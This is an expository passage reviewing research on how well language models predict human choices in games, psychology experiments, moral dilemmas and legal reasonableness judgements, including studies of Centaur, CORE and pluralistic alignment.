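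The prompt format made little difference. Base models won about five times as often whether both models received plain text or the chat layout, which the base models had never trained on.

Base models did better only once the players had some shared history. In the first round, post-trained models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8, respectively.

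### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

Shapira and colleagues explain this pattern by distinguishing normative theories, which say how people should act, from descriptive ones, which say how they do act. The prisoner's dilemma, one of the two repeated matrix games, shows how the two can diverge. Each player either cooperates or defects. With illustrative payoffs, your points are as follows:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
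|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

If the game lasts one round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. The standard theory extends this to ten rounds by reasoning backwards. No rounds follow round ten, so both players should defect in it. Cooperating in round nine is then pointless, since it can't affect round ten, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Two players who follow the theory earn 10 points each, while two who cooperate throughout earn 30 each.

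Many people instead start by cooperating and retaliate when the other player defects. The table shows a made-up game in which one person always copies the opponent's previous move. It also shows two simple predictions, one from the theory and one from the assumption that people always cooperate.

| Round | Opponent | Person | Predicted by theory | Predicted by constant cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
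| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| 4 | defects | defects | defects | cooperates |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | defects | cooperates |
| 6 | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates |

The theory's prediction is right in two rounds, and a prediction of constant cooperation is right in four. Neither prediction changes from round to round, so neither can help identify the rounds in which this person will defect. To do that, a model has to use the opponent's previous move. Round one has no previous move, which fits the finding that base models have no advantage there.

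Shapira and colleagues call post-trained models normative, but the word covers two standards that conflict in these games. Raters tend to approve of cooperative and fair answers, while the textbook answer is to defect. A model biased towards either standard could underestimate how much people respond to each other.

Retaliation isn't necessarily a mistake. The argument for constant defection assumes that both players are self-interested and expect each other to follow the same reasoning. Against someone who copies your last move, defecting in all ten rounds earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, while cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. So a model that fails to predict retaliation has missed something useful about people, not just a bias.

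Shapira and colleagues leave open which features of repeated play give base models their advantage, so retaliation is a possible but unproven explanation. The opponents in all four kinds of game were also language models, though participants either didn't know this or knew only that it was possible.

### Single decisions

If the advantage depends on shared history, it should disappear in one-round games. Shapira and colleagues tested this with 2,416 such games and about 93,000 human decisions. Post-trained models won 57 comparisons to 14 and were ahead in all 12 types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma.

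People's choices in these games were fairly close to the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Their choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, compared with an average of 0.41 for post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for base models' predictions. Leaning towards theory therefore helps a model predict people's choices when those choices are close to theory. Textbooks also discuss such games at length, so the models may have had more training on them.

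Post-trained models also won by 62 to 28 on 1,001 choices between lotteries. One lottery might pay $10 with a 60 percent chance and $2 otherwise, and the other $7 with an 80 percent chance and $1 otherwise. The first is worth $6.80 on average and the second $5.80, so a model that can do the arithmetic can make a good guess about which one most people will prefer.

These results count against the idea that post-training damages models generally, because that should have made predictions worse everywhere. But they are hard to reconcile with Psych-201, where post-trained models did worse in every domain, including risky choices. The scoring may explain part of the difference. For lotteries and one-round games, Shapira and colleagues correlated each model's probabilities with the share of people who chose an option. A model whose probabilities are too extreme can still correlate well if it ranks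 the problems correctly, but its log loss will be poor. In many of the Psych-201 gambling experiments, people also choose repeatedly and learn from the outcomes, which makes these experiments more like the repeated games.

### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) post-trained a language model to predict people's choices rather than to give correct or helpful answers. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and called the result Centaur. They trained it on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 has 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The researchers left the original model unchanged and added a small set of adjustable numbers, equal to 0.15 percent of its size. They tuned these so that the model would give higher probabilities to the choices people had made.

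They tested Centaur on people whose data it had never seen, then on experiments that differed more and more from its training. The table gives the average log loss. Psychologists designed the specialised models for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
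| Choice between three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

On familiar experiments, the drop from 0.58 to 0.44 means that the typical probability given to a person's actual choice rose from about 56 to 64 percent. This is an effect size of 0.20, which counts as small even though the change in predictions is noticeable. The losses from ordinary post-training can likewise be noticeable even if their effect sizes count as small.

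In the later study with Psych-201, Centaur predicted people better on tasks that weren't in its training data. The average effect was 0.28 (standard error 0.10), so the true average could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.5. Even so, this is good evidence that further training can make a model more human-like, and that the losses in other models come from what developers trained them to do.

### Predicting a choice and behaving like a person

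Some critics argue that Centaur's predictions make it look more human-like than it is. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that a very poor theory can predict well if it sees a person's real choices at every step. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines, and after 50 turns the better machine becomes the worse one. A model that predicts the person will repeat their last choice is right on every turn except the few when they switch. If the same model plays on its own, it may never switch.

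They therefore had Centaur play by itself, with its own choices fed back into the transcript. In the slot-machine game, one machine paid out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, until the odds swapped. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. A version of Llama without the training on human choices switched more convincingly, although its predictions were worse. The benchmark in this game was a simple learning model rather than real participants, so the result is stronger evidence that Centaur fails to adapt than that it differs from people.

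The researchers did use human data for the horizon task, in which people explore an uncertain option more when they have more turns left to benefit from what they learn. They found that Centaur did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported in the original paper that Centaur earned about as much as people on this task (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Both findings could be right, because the two groups looked at different statistics and a model can match people's average score without changing its behaviour over time as they do.

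Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which wasn't in its training data. Players have to work out a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do. Of the three tasks, this is the best candidate for a capability gap, because people can do it and Centaur struggled even though it only had to play, not imitate a particular person.

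### Does Centaur use the task or a shortcut?

Other critics suspected that Centaur predicts choices mainly from patterns in earlier choices. Two studies had found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when researchers removed the instructions or removed everything except the choice history, though each study covered only four experiments.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated the test on 27 experiments. They used eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur. They measured how much of a model's advantage over chance remained after they removed information:

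R = (ln k − altered loss) / (ln k − original loss)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the log loss from giving each option equal probability. R is 1 if the model predicts as well as before and 0 if it is no better than chance. With two options, the log loss from chance is 0.69. If a model's loss rises from 0.49 to 0.59, it has lost half of its advantage over chance, and R is 0.5.

| What the model received | R |
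|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| No task instructions | 0.84 |
| Only generic wording for what people saw and what happened | −0.12 |
| Little more than the earlier choices | −0.26 |

For the third row, Oh and Gobet replaced details such as the number of points won with phrases like "some points" and cut the instructions to a minimum. The models then did worse than chance, so on average they had relied heavily on what people had seen and been told.

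The size of the drop may overstate this reliance. A model that lacks information could score 0 by giving every option equal probability. A score below 0 means it gave high probability to choices people didn't make, perhaps because it had never trained on such vague transcripts. The test also used models related to Centaur rather than Centaur itself. Even so, the results make it unlikely that models of this kind depend on choice history alone.

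Oh and Gobet also found that a model's size hardly mattered on familiar experiments. With enough adjustable numbers added, a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. Size mattered much more on 18 new experiments from Psych-201. All 14 of their trained models beat the best untrained one on familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. Centaur's gain on new tasks may therefore depend on starting with a large model.

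A model trained on people's answers in one experiment can have trouble predicting people in a similar one. Hou trained models on people's answers to distorted pictures, and these models usually predicted people better than models trained on the correct labels. In a second experiment with other pictures and participants, the models trained on correct labels had the lower log loss in 29 of 36 comparisons. When a person made a mistake, the models trained on human answers were still 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to pick the same wrong answer.

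### Can a prediction explain anything?

Another criticism would apply even if Centaur's predictions were perfect. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that cognitive scientists mainly want explanations, which successful prediction doesn't provide. It adds that Centaur lacks the basic limits of human thinking and behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. It also notes that Centaur's creators called it a unified model of human cognition in their first draft but toned down their claims in the published paper.

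In the two-step task, people choose between options that usually, but not always, lead to particular places where they may find a reward. Some plan ahead using what they know about where each option leads, while others mostly repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Centaur reproduced this mix of strategies, but *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that nothing in Centaur's design explicitly evaluates the first choice by planning ahead. We can't tell from similar behaviour whether Centaur plans, or how people plan.

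One reply is that a good predictor can help researchers find a theory even if it isn't one itself. Oh and Gobet suggest using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable. If a theory predicts much less than that, it leaves something unexplained. Centaur's creators gave an example in which people chose between two products using ratings from four experts. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and a simple rule did not. These choices suggested that people weigh the number of good ratings against the reliability of the experts. A formula based on this idea fitted the data as well as Centaur did, and a person can understand it.

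Binz and Schulz, two of Centaur's creators, have since built CORE, a model that starts from psychological theory (*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, 2026). CORE stores associations in several layers of memory, lets them fade, and records mainly what its memory failed to predict. The context determines what it stores, retrieves and forgets. CORE has 452,608 parameters, less than a hundred-thousandth as many as Centaur, but it predicted people's choices better than Centaur did in 47 of 62 studies.

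That comparison favours CORE because it had trained on other people's data from all 62 studies, whereas Centaur had trained on an earlier collection with different transcripts. Letting CORE take part in the experiments by itself was a more informative test. CORE reproduced 50 of 67 effects that the original studies had found in people, including all 11 on exploration. It did worst on language and social judgement, reproducing 7 of 12 effects, probably because it has no information about the world outside the laboratory.

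CORE partly addresses the criticism because its builders chose each component based on earlier theories and showed that removing any of them makes its predictions worse. But Binz and Schulz accept that its computations are still hard to interpret. For instance, they know that it learns what to remember and forget, but they have no theory of how it makes that selection.

### A lost ability, a lost bias or a different role

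A post-trained model could predict people less well than its base model for at least three reasons. It may have lost the ability to make the prediction, it may no longer share a human bias, or it may be answering as an assistant instead of as the participant.

The wrong answer to "seaplane" is a simple human error. A model that becomes more confident in the correct answer will predict this person's answer less well, but it hasn't lost anything its users are likely to need. Some of the gap in reasoning experiments may be harmless in the same way. Failing to predict people matters more in bargaining, because an adviser who can't tell when the other side will reject an offer gives bad advice. If post-trained models have a capability gap in these studies, it is more likely to be in bargaining than in reasoning.

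Either result could occur because the model answers as an assistant instead of predicting the participant's choice. The transcripts address the participant as "you", and a model trained as an assistant may respond with what it rates as the best answer. The same model might correctly predict that people retaliate if asked directly what people would do.

Shapira and colleagues tried changing the models' role through the instructions. When they told models to predict what a participant had decided, base models still won 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation. Asking the models to play a selfish person or someone who follows gut feeling didn't help either, so a simple misunderstanding of the role is unlikely to be the main cause.

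But the researchers took each model's prediction directly from its probabilities, without letting it reason first, and post-trained models often do better when they can reason before answering. In the test of subtracting fractions, Gemini was much better at predicting which questions pupils would find hard when it had a detailed description of what each pupil could do. A similar prompt for bargaining might describe how people usually respond to an unfair offer and ask the model to work out what this person will do. If that closed the gap, it would mean the model already had the ability.

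Centaur's success doesn't show whether Llama already had the knowledge needed to predict people or gained it through Centaur's training. That training adjusted about 105 million numbers, which is only 0.15 percent of Llama's 70 billion but more than 200 times as many as CORE has in total. Since CORE learned to predict people from scratch, Centaur's additions had plenty of room to learn new patterns too.

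The Psych-201 study and the one on games also don't report how accurately people predict one another's choices from these transcripts. People may be poor at guessing who will accept an offer, in which case a model that is equally poor doesn't have a capability gap. Researchers could test this by showing people the same unfinished games and asking them to predict the next move.

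## Moral judgement and advice where people disagree

Predicting what people will do is useful to a researcher or a negotiator, but many users want advice on what they should do. People often disagree about that, so a comparison has to measure both whether a model leans the same way as most people and whether its answers vary as much as theirs.

### Advice on everyday dilemmas

For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues had a language model turn statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness from psychological questionnaires into short requests for advice. People checked the results, leaving 2,262 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. For each dilemma, ten people from a pool of 550 said which action was preferable, and 25 models each gave advice 20 times.

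When all ten people agreed, the large models nearly always recommended the same action. When at least 80 but fewer than 90 percent of people agreed, the large models matched the majority in only about 80 to 85 percent of dilemmas. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters often did little better than chance on this second group of dilemmas. The table gives three cases in which a model disagreed with most people.

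| Dilemma | What people preferred | What the model advised |
|---|---|---|
| Book a trip to Iceland in a sale that ends in five minutes, without checking savings or work schedule | Wait (100%) | Book now (Grok 4) |
| Admit to a team worried about layoffs that you, their manager, are afraid too | Hide the fear (90%) | Admit it (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Confront a colleague who is spreading lies about you, in an office that dislikes conflict | Confront them now (80%) | Let it go (Gemini 3 Flash) |

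Reading through such cases, the researchers noticed that models tended to favour openness at work where people advised composure, and keeping the peace where people would stand their ground. The models also sometimes urged quick action where people would check the practicalities first.

Some of this advice is defensible. Claude argued that admitting fear builds trust, and ten people's preference for hiding it doesn't show that hiding it works better. The advice about Iceland is harder to defend, because the user didn't know whether they could afford the trip.

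On dilemmas that split people evenly, an average of more than 91 percent of a model's replies recommended the same action. Different models also tended to recommend the same action as each other. When the researchers took one reply from each of ten models from different families, an average of more than 83 percent of those replies agreed. Ten answers drawn from an evenly split population would average 62 percent agreement.

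These figures describe what models recommend when a user insists on a clear answer. The instructions limited replies to two sentences and told the models to choose exactly one action. Without these instructions, most models tended to say both actions were possible. People were allowed to answer that the two actions were about equally good, but did so only 7 percent of the time.

The models' descriptions of their own advice poorly matched what they recommended. All 25 rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet on dilemmas that divided people, most of them chose the impulsive action more than half the time.

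### What ten raters can show

Ten people are too few to establish where a population stands on a single dilemma. If the population is evenly split, eight or more of the ten will still agree about 11 percent of the time:

2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.109

The numbers in brackets are how many ways exactly eight, nine or ten people can choose a given action. The 2 is there because they could choose either action, and 1,024 is the number of possible sets of ten answers.

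Some dilemmas that seemed to have a clear majority were therefore probably toss-ups. If a third of the dilemmas split the population evenly and the rest split it 90/10, about 18 percent of the dilemmas on which exactly eight of ten raters agreed would be even splits. A model that leaned the right way on every 90/10 dilemma would still contradict the raters on about half of the even splits, and would score 91 percent instead of 100. Chance could explain part of the large models' shortfall. Unanimous agreement is much more reliable evidence of a real majority, since ten people from an evenly split population all agree only 0.2 percent of the time.

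### Verdicts from a Reddit forum

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, had more answers to work with, about 32 per dilemma. They took 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers judge whether they were in the wrong. They sorted the comments into "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and collected the same number of verdicts from language models. Their measure was

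Δ = |share of people who judged the act acceptable − share of model verdicts that did|

With only two options, this equals the total variation distance.

The best single models, from OpenAI's GPT family, had an average difference of 0.25. A panel that drew its verdicts from all ten models did slightly better, at 0.22. On the most divided dilemmas, the difference rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the panel. Even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable".

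We can learn little from the overall average by itself. Agreement among the commenters was spread fairly evenly between 50 and 100 percent, so tossing a coin for every verdict or always giving the majority's verdict would also produce an average difference of about 0.25. The result for divided dilemmas is more informative, because two groups of 32 people from an evenly split population would differ by only about 0.10 on average.

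However, the commenters read the original posts, while the models read retellings by GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers used to stop models from recalling the forum's verdicts. A retelling can leave out the detail that made half the readers angry. Such omissions may explain part of the gap, but they wouldn't explain why a model gives nearly the same verdict every time.

Russo and colleagues also sorted the values that people and models mentioned in their explanations into 60 types. The ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions and 35.2 percent of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. When the researchers gave models a sample of the values that people tend to raise about each type of dilemma, the match with human verdicts improved by 64 percent. The models could therefore use a wider range of values when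 the researchers supplied it from human data.

People and models can also reach the same verdict for different reasons, just as a model could give a correct grid in ConceptARC with an unintended rule. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and reasons from people and models for 500 moral questions. The models often agreed with the majority's verdict, but even then they gave different weight than people did to considerations such as harm, respect and keeping promises. Such a model might disagree with people on a new case where those considerations conflict.

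### What counts as reasonable in law

Courts often have to decide whether someone acted reasonably, for instance whether a shop took too long to mop up a spill. The law sets no number of minutes, and juries of ordinary people often make the judgement. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, by Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, put 25 questions of this kind to 500 people and 26 models. About half the people gave the amount they thought reasonable and the rest gave the amount they thought ideal, so the direct comparison with the models uses about 250 people.

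The typical answers were often close, but some differed considerably.

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal from the country | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
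| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues see a lean towards the government and corporations, but the models may have been repeating existing rules. US federal law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final deportation order, the same as the models' median answer. The researchers think the answers to most of their questions are unlikely to be in the training data, but the answer to this one may well be. If the models were recalling the law, a user could learn from their answer what the government may do, but a lawyer who wants to know what a jury might accept would still need the human answer.

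On most questions, the models' answers also varied less than people's. When the question was how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, nearly all the models' answers were 24 hours, as if the law set a fixed rule. But their answers varied more than people's on immigrant detention, where they were typically 60 days from their own median, compared with 8 days for people.

### Three ways to obtain a distribution

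All three studies measured the models' spread by collecting many separate answers. There are other ways to do it, and they can give very different pictures of the same model:

- **Token probabilities.** The researcher reads off the probability that the model assigns to each answer option before it writes anything.
- **Repeated answers.** The researcher asks the same question many times and counts the answers, or asks for a long list of answers in one reply.
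- **A stated estimate.** The researcher asks what share of people would choose each option, and the model writes down percentages.

If the answer is a single letter and the model doesn't reason first, asking many times is just a slower way to measure the token probabilities. Both show how strongly the model favours its own answer. When the model lists several answers in one reply, though, it can balance each new answer against the earlier ones. Asking the model to estimate how people would answer separates its confidence from people's disagreement, because it can give a 60/40 split with high confidence and repeat that estimate every time.

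*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) used a biased coin to show that a model can have the right probability and still fail to produce random answers that match it. The researchers told a model how often the coin came up heads and asked it to simulate a flip. Its token probabilities were far from that rate, but when it listed 30 flips or stated the probability instead, the result was much closer.

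They then asked models to reproduce the views of particular groups, such as Democrats or women, on political questions, cultural values and books. The table gives the average total variation distance from the groups' real answers. Spreading the answers evenly over the options would give a distance of 0.36.

| Model | Token probabilities | List of 30 answers | Stated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
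| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

GPT-4 was the worst of the three, and much worse than an even spread, when judged by token probabilities, but the best when judged by its stated estimates. Some of the error in the lists is unavoidable, since even 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would be about 0.12 away from it. Much of GPT-4's problem with token probabilities was overconfidence. Flattening them with a temperature, the same kind of correction that Hou used for distorted pictures, reduced GPT-4's distance from the true distribution to 0.27 but hardly helped Llama.

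Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess how the groups had answered, a comparison that the studies of bargaining and repeated games lacked. On the political questions and the books, people's guesses were 0.25 away from the real answers and GPT-4's stated estimates were 0.20 away. The researchers weren't impressed by GPT-4's lead, because people are known to be bad at guessing their political opponents' views, and nobody would base a survey on such guesses. But GPT-4's error isn't evidence of a capability gap if people do no better.

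### Asking models about people's disagreement

In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether stated estimates also work for moral questions. They had 727 Americans rate the morality of actions in 144 scenarios from −4 to 4, and used 36 survey questions about family and gender roles from 32 countries. For one method, they asked models for the proportion of people who would choose each rating. For another, they asked for the mean and standard deviation and built a bell-shaped distribution from them. The table gives the total variation distance from people's answers.

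| Method | GPT-5, moral scenarios | GPT-4.1, survey with all countries combined |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Stated mean and standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Stated proportions | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Average of the two stated methods | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The comparison on the moral scenarios isn't quite fair to repeated answers, because for those the model was asked for its own rating, whereas for the stated methods it was asked about a sample of people. In the survey, the model had to give its repeated answers as a randomly chosen participant. They were still far worse, so the difference in questions can't fully explain the gap.

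Stated proportions don't suit every model. The smaller Qwen-3-32B gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and it did better when it gave a mean and standard deviation instead. But the resulting bell curve has a single peak, so it can't represent two opposing camps.

These results change what we can conclude from the studies of everyday dilemmas and Reddit verdicts. A model that always advises a manager to admit fear may still be able to predict that people are divided about it. If so, its uniform advice reflects how it acts as an adviser, not a failure to understand people. This remains a plausible guess, because nobody has yet asked the 25 models to estimate how people split on those dilemmas.

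A model's confidence seems to be a better guide to how much people disagree than to how accurate the model is. GPT-5 was less confident about scenarios on which people disagreed more (a correlation of −0.44), but its confidence had almost no relation to how far its rating was from people's average (−0.02). Its confidence could therefore help warn a user that a question is contested, but wouldn't show whether its answer matched most people's.

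Dillion and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study in which rewording moral scenarios had made models' ratings less like people's. Some of the reworded scenarios made little sense, such as one in which someone "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". People found the new versions more confusing and disagreed more about them. After the researchers accounted for this confusion and disagreement, the models' extra error on the reworded scenarios was no longer statistically significant. The original test had therefore partly measured how well its scenarios were written, although 30 pairs of scenarios are too few to rule out a real weakness in the models.

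### Where stated estimates still fail

The SimBench study by Hu and colleagues tempers this optimism, because its best score, 40.8 out of 100, came from stated estimates. Scores varied widely by subject. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the top model, scored 67 on a survey of American opinion. On dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, it scored −38, and the other four leading models also did worse than guessing an even spread of answers. Models also did badly on questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, possibly because their training discourages them from endorsing either.

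The effect of post-training depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement with normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when answers are spread evenly over the options. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points where people largely agreed. The benefit disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, roughly a 76/24 split on a yes-or-no question. On more divided questions, the base models did better.

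The base models' distributions came from token probabilities and the post-trained models' from stated estimates, so the results can't show how much of the difference comes from training alone.

### Whose answers form the reference

These comparisons only show how well a model matches the people researchers asked. The people who rated everyday dilemmas were mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom. Their average support for each trait varied little with age, gender or nationality, but groups with similar averages may still have disagreed on individual dilemmas. The Reddit commenters chose to join a forum for judging strangers, and may have read each other's verdicts before giving their own. The 32-country survey is stronger because it used a representative sample of at least 1,000 adults in each country.

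Even a good sample of people from one country may not represent people in another. In that survey, GPT-4.1's estimates of average answers had a mean squared error of 0.25 for the United States and 0.84 for Japan. The models were not consistently more accurate for Western countries. Llama 3.3 70B was most accurate for India and South Africa, and both models' estimates for France were among their least accurate.

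Combining answers from several countries can produce a split that matches none of them. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 90 percent of people approve of something in one and 10 percent in the other. The combined split is 50/50, so a model that reproduces it perfectly is off by 40 percentage points for each country.

Researchers can ask a model to represent a particular group instead, but this introduces other errors. In SimBench, Hu and colleagues found that scores fell by about 10 points when models had to predict the answers of people with a given level of religious practice, by 5 for political groups and by about 1 for men or women. They had picked questions on which groups differed strongly, so the usual loss is probably smaller.

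Some of these errors are stereotypes. When Meister and colleagues asked models to answer as Democrats, the models chose "very likely" 25 percent of the time for how likely they were to read a given book, while real Democrats chose it 12 percent of the time. Showing the models the group's real answers to five similar questions made their estimates much more accurate.

A model may also resemble some groups more than others without being instructed to. In the study of legal reasonableness, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, graduates and people aged 45 or over, with effect sizes between 0.10 and 0.25. The groups themselves differed reliably on only 3 of the 25 questions, so there was little room for the models to be closer to one group than another.

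### Should one assistant mirror a population?

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes three ways a model could respond to disagreement. Under distributional pluralism, its answers occur in roughly the same proportions as people's. Under Overton pluralism, named after the range of ideas the mainstream finds acceptable, it presents all the reasonable views. Under steerable pluralism, it adopts a particular perspective to suit the situation or the user.

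The obvious aim for a model that stands in for survey participants is to give each answer as often as people do. The main argument for an adviser doing the same is scale. If millions of people ask one assistant about a dilemma that divides them evenly and it always gives the same answer, it pushes them all in one direction. The high agreement between models from different companies makes this worse, because people who ask a different model will usually get the same answer.

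An assistant that matched the proportions of people's answers would choose each user's advice at random. On a dilemma that splits people 60/40, its advice would agree with a randomly chosen user's own view 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60 percent if it always took the majority's side. The minority's advice would go to random users rather than the people it suits, and the same user might get opposite answers on different days. Where nine people in ten have good reasons for their choice, the assistant would still give one user in ten the worse advice.

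The comparison by Taubenfeld and colleagues is a warning about questions on which assistants give uniform advice but people disagree. The paper leaves open what an assistant should do in those cases, and it doesn't argue that assistants should sample their advice from the population.

Presenting several views avoids the lottery, and a model that can estimate disagreement is well suited to doing this. Dillion and colleagues suggest telling users when a question is contested, so that one view doesn't look like the only reasonable answer. The models already do a crude version of this when they answer that both options are possible, a tendency that the study of everyday dilemmas had to suppress.

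Researchers would have to test that ability differently. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes benchmarks that check how many of the viewpoints people express also appear in a model's answers, whatever their proportions. Variety alone isn't enough, because a model can produce many different answers without covering the positions people hold (*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, 2026). Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and counting how many people hold each view can't settle that.

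A list of views may not help the user decide. The manager who is afraid of layoffs could learn that most people would hide the fear and some would admit it, and still not know which to do. A good adviser might first ask what the team already knows and how it has taken bad news before. The studies of dilemmas here didn't let models ask such questions, so they can't show whether a model would adapt its advice to the person.

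## Whether human behaviour should be the standard

Most of the comparisons so far use people's answers as the reference. That suits a model that stands in for survey participants, but it is less clearly right for one that acts as an adviser, a tutor or a driver. Some researchers argue that AI systems have to resemble people to be safe and useful. Others argue that resemblance would pass on people's faults or limit what the systems can do.

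### Behaving like people, predicting them and serving them

Suppose a shopper wants the lowest price on a $100 coat. One shop takes 20 percent off and then another 25 percent off the reduced price. A second shop takes 42 percent off. Someone in a hurry may add 20 and 25, get 45 and go to the first shop. But the first shop charges 100 × 0.80 × 0.75 = $60, and the second charges $58. We can compare four AI assistants in a hypothetical case where 60 of 100 shoppers make this mistake.

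| Assistant | Its own choice | Its prediction for 100 shoppers | What it does for the shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Second shop | 95 choose the second shop | Gives the right answer if asked, but doesn't expect the mistake |
| B | First shop 60 percent of the time | 60 choose the first shop | Gives the wrong answer more often than not |
| C | Second shop | 60 choose the first shop | Gives the right answer and warns about adding discounts |
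| D | Second shop | 60 choose the first shop | Works for the first shop and advises it to keep the double discount |

Assistant B matches people's choices perfectly, with a total variation distance of 0, but gives bad advice. The other three assistants are each 0.6 away from people, so comparing choices doesn't distinguish them. Asking for predictions shows that A understands shoppers less well than C and D. It doesn't distinguish C from D, which have the same knowledge but use it to benefit different people.

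Behaving like people, being able to predict them and serving their considered aims are therefore different. A considered aim is what someone would want after thinking it over with the relevant facts, which here is the cheaper coat. Behavioural alignment concerns only whether a system behaves like people, while value alignment is close to serving their considered aims.

Some real models have resembled assistant A. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models predict people's choices in 9,831 problems, such as whether to take a certain $5 or a 50 percent chance of $10. A simple standard of rationality is to choose the option that pays more on average. People's choices correlated with this standard at 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated with the standard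 at 0.94 but with people's choices at only 0.61.

The models in that study date from 2024. Bini and colleagues (2026) report that more advanced models are more human-like in tasks about preferences, but often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs. That finding concerns the models' own answers, so it doesn't show whether newer models are better at predicting people.

People also tend to overestimate how rational others are. When Liu and colleagues showed GPT-4o what someone had chosen and asked what that person liked, its answers correlated with people's answers at 0.97. A model that overestimates how rational people are may therefore seem human to its users.

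### Sharing people's concepts

One argument for the human standard is that AI systems and people must share concepts before they can share values. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) reaches this conclusion and calls the sharing of concepts "concept alignment". A person who wants to divide juice fairly, for example, needs some idea of how much juice there is. The paper points out that young children think a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult who both want to be fair may therefore disagree about who got more.

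A system can use words correctly without understanding them. One image classifier learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs, so its labels were right as long as the wolves stood in snow. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made a more general point with the example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" near a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an attached part of a rabbit, and watching the speaker won't settle which.

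The same group had tested a version of the idea in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023). In its example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but Alice doesn't know that, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude she prefers fast food.

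Programs that infer people's goals from their actions usually make this assumption. The technique, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the preferences that would make the observed actions sensible. Rane and colleagues added the person's own view of the situation to the calculation:

P(R, C | path) ∝ P(path | R, C) × P(R, C)

Here R is what the person wants, C is how the person understands the map, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The program calculates how likely the path would be under every combination of R and C.

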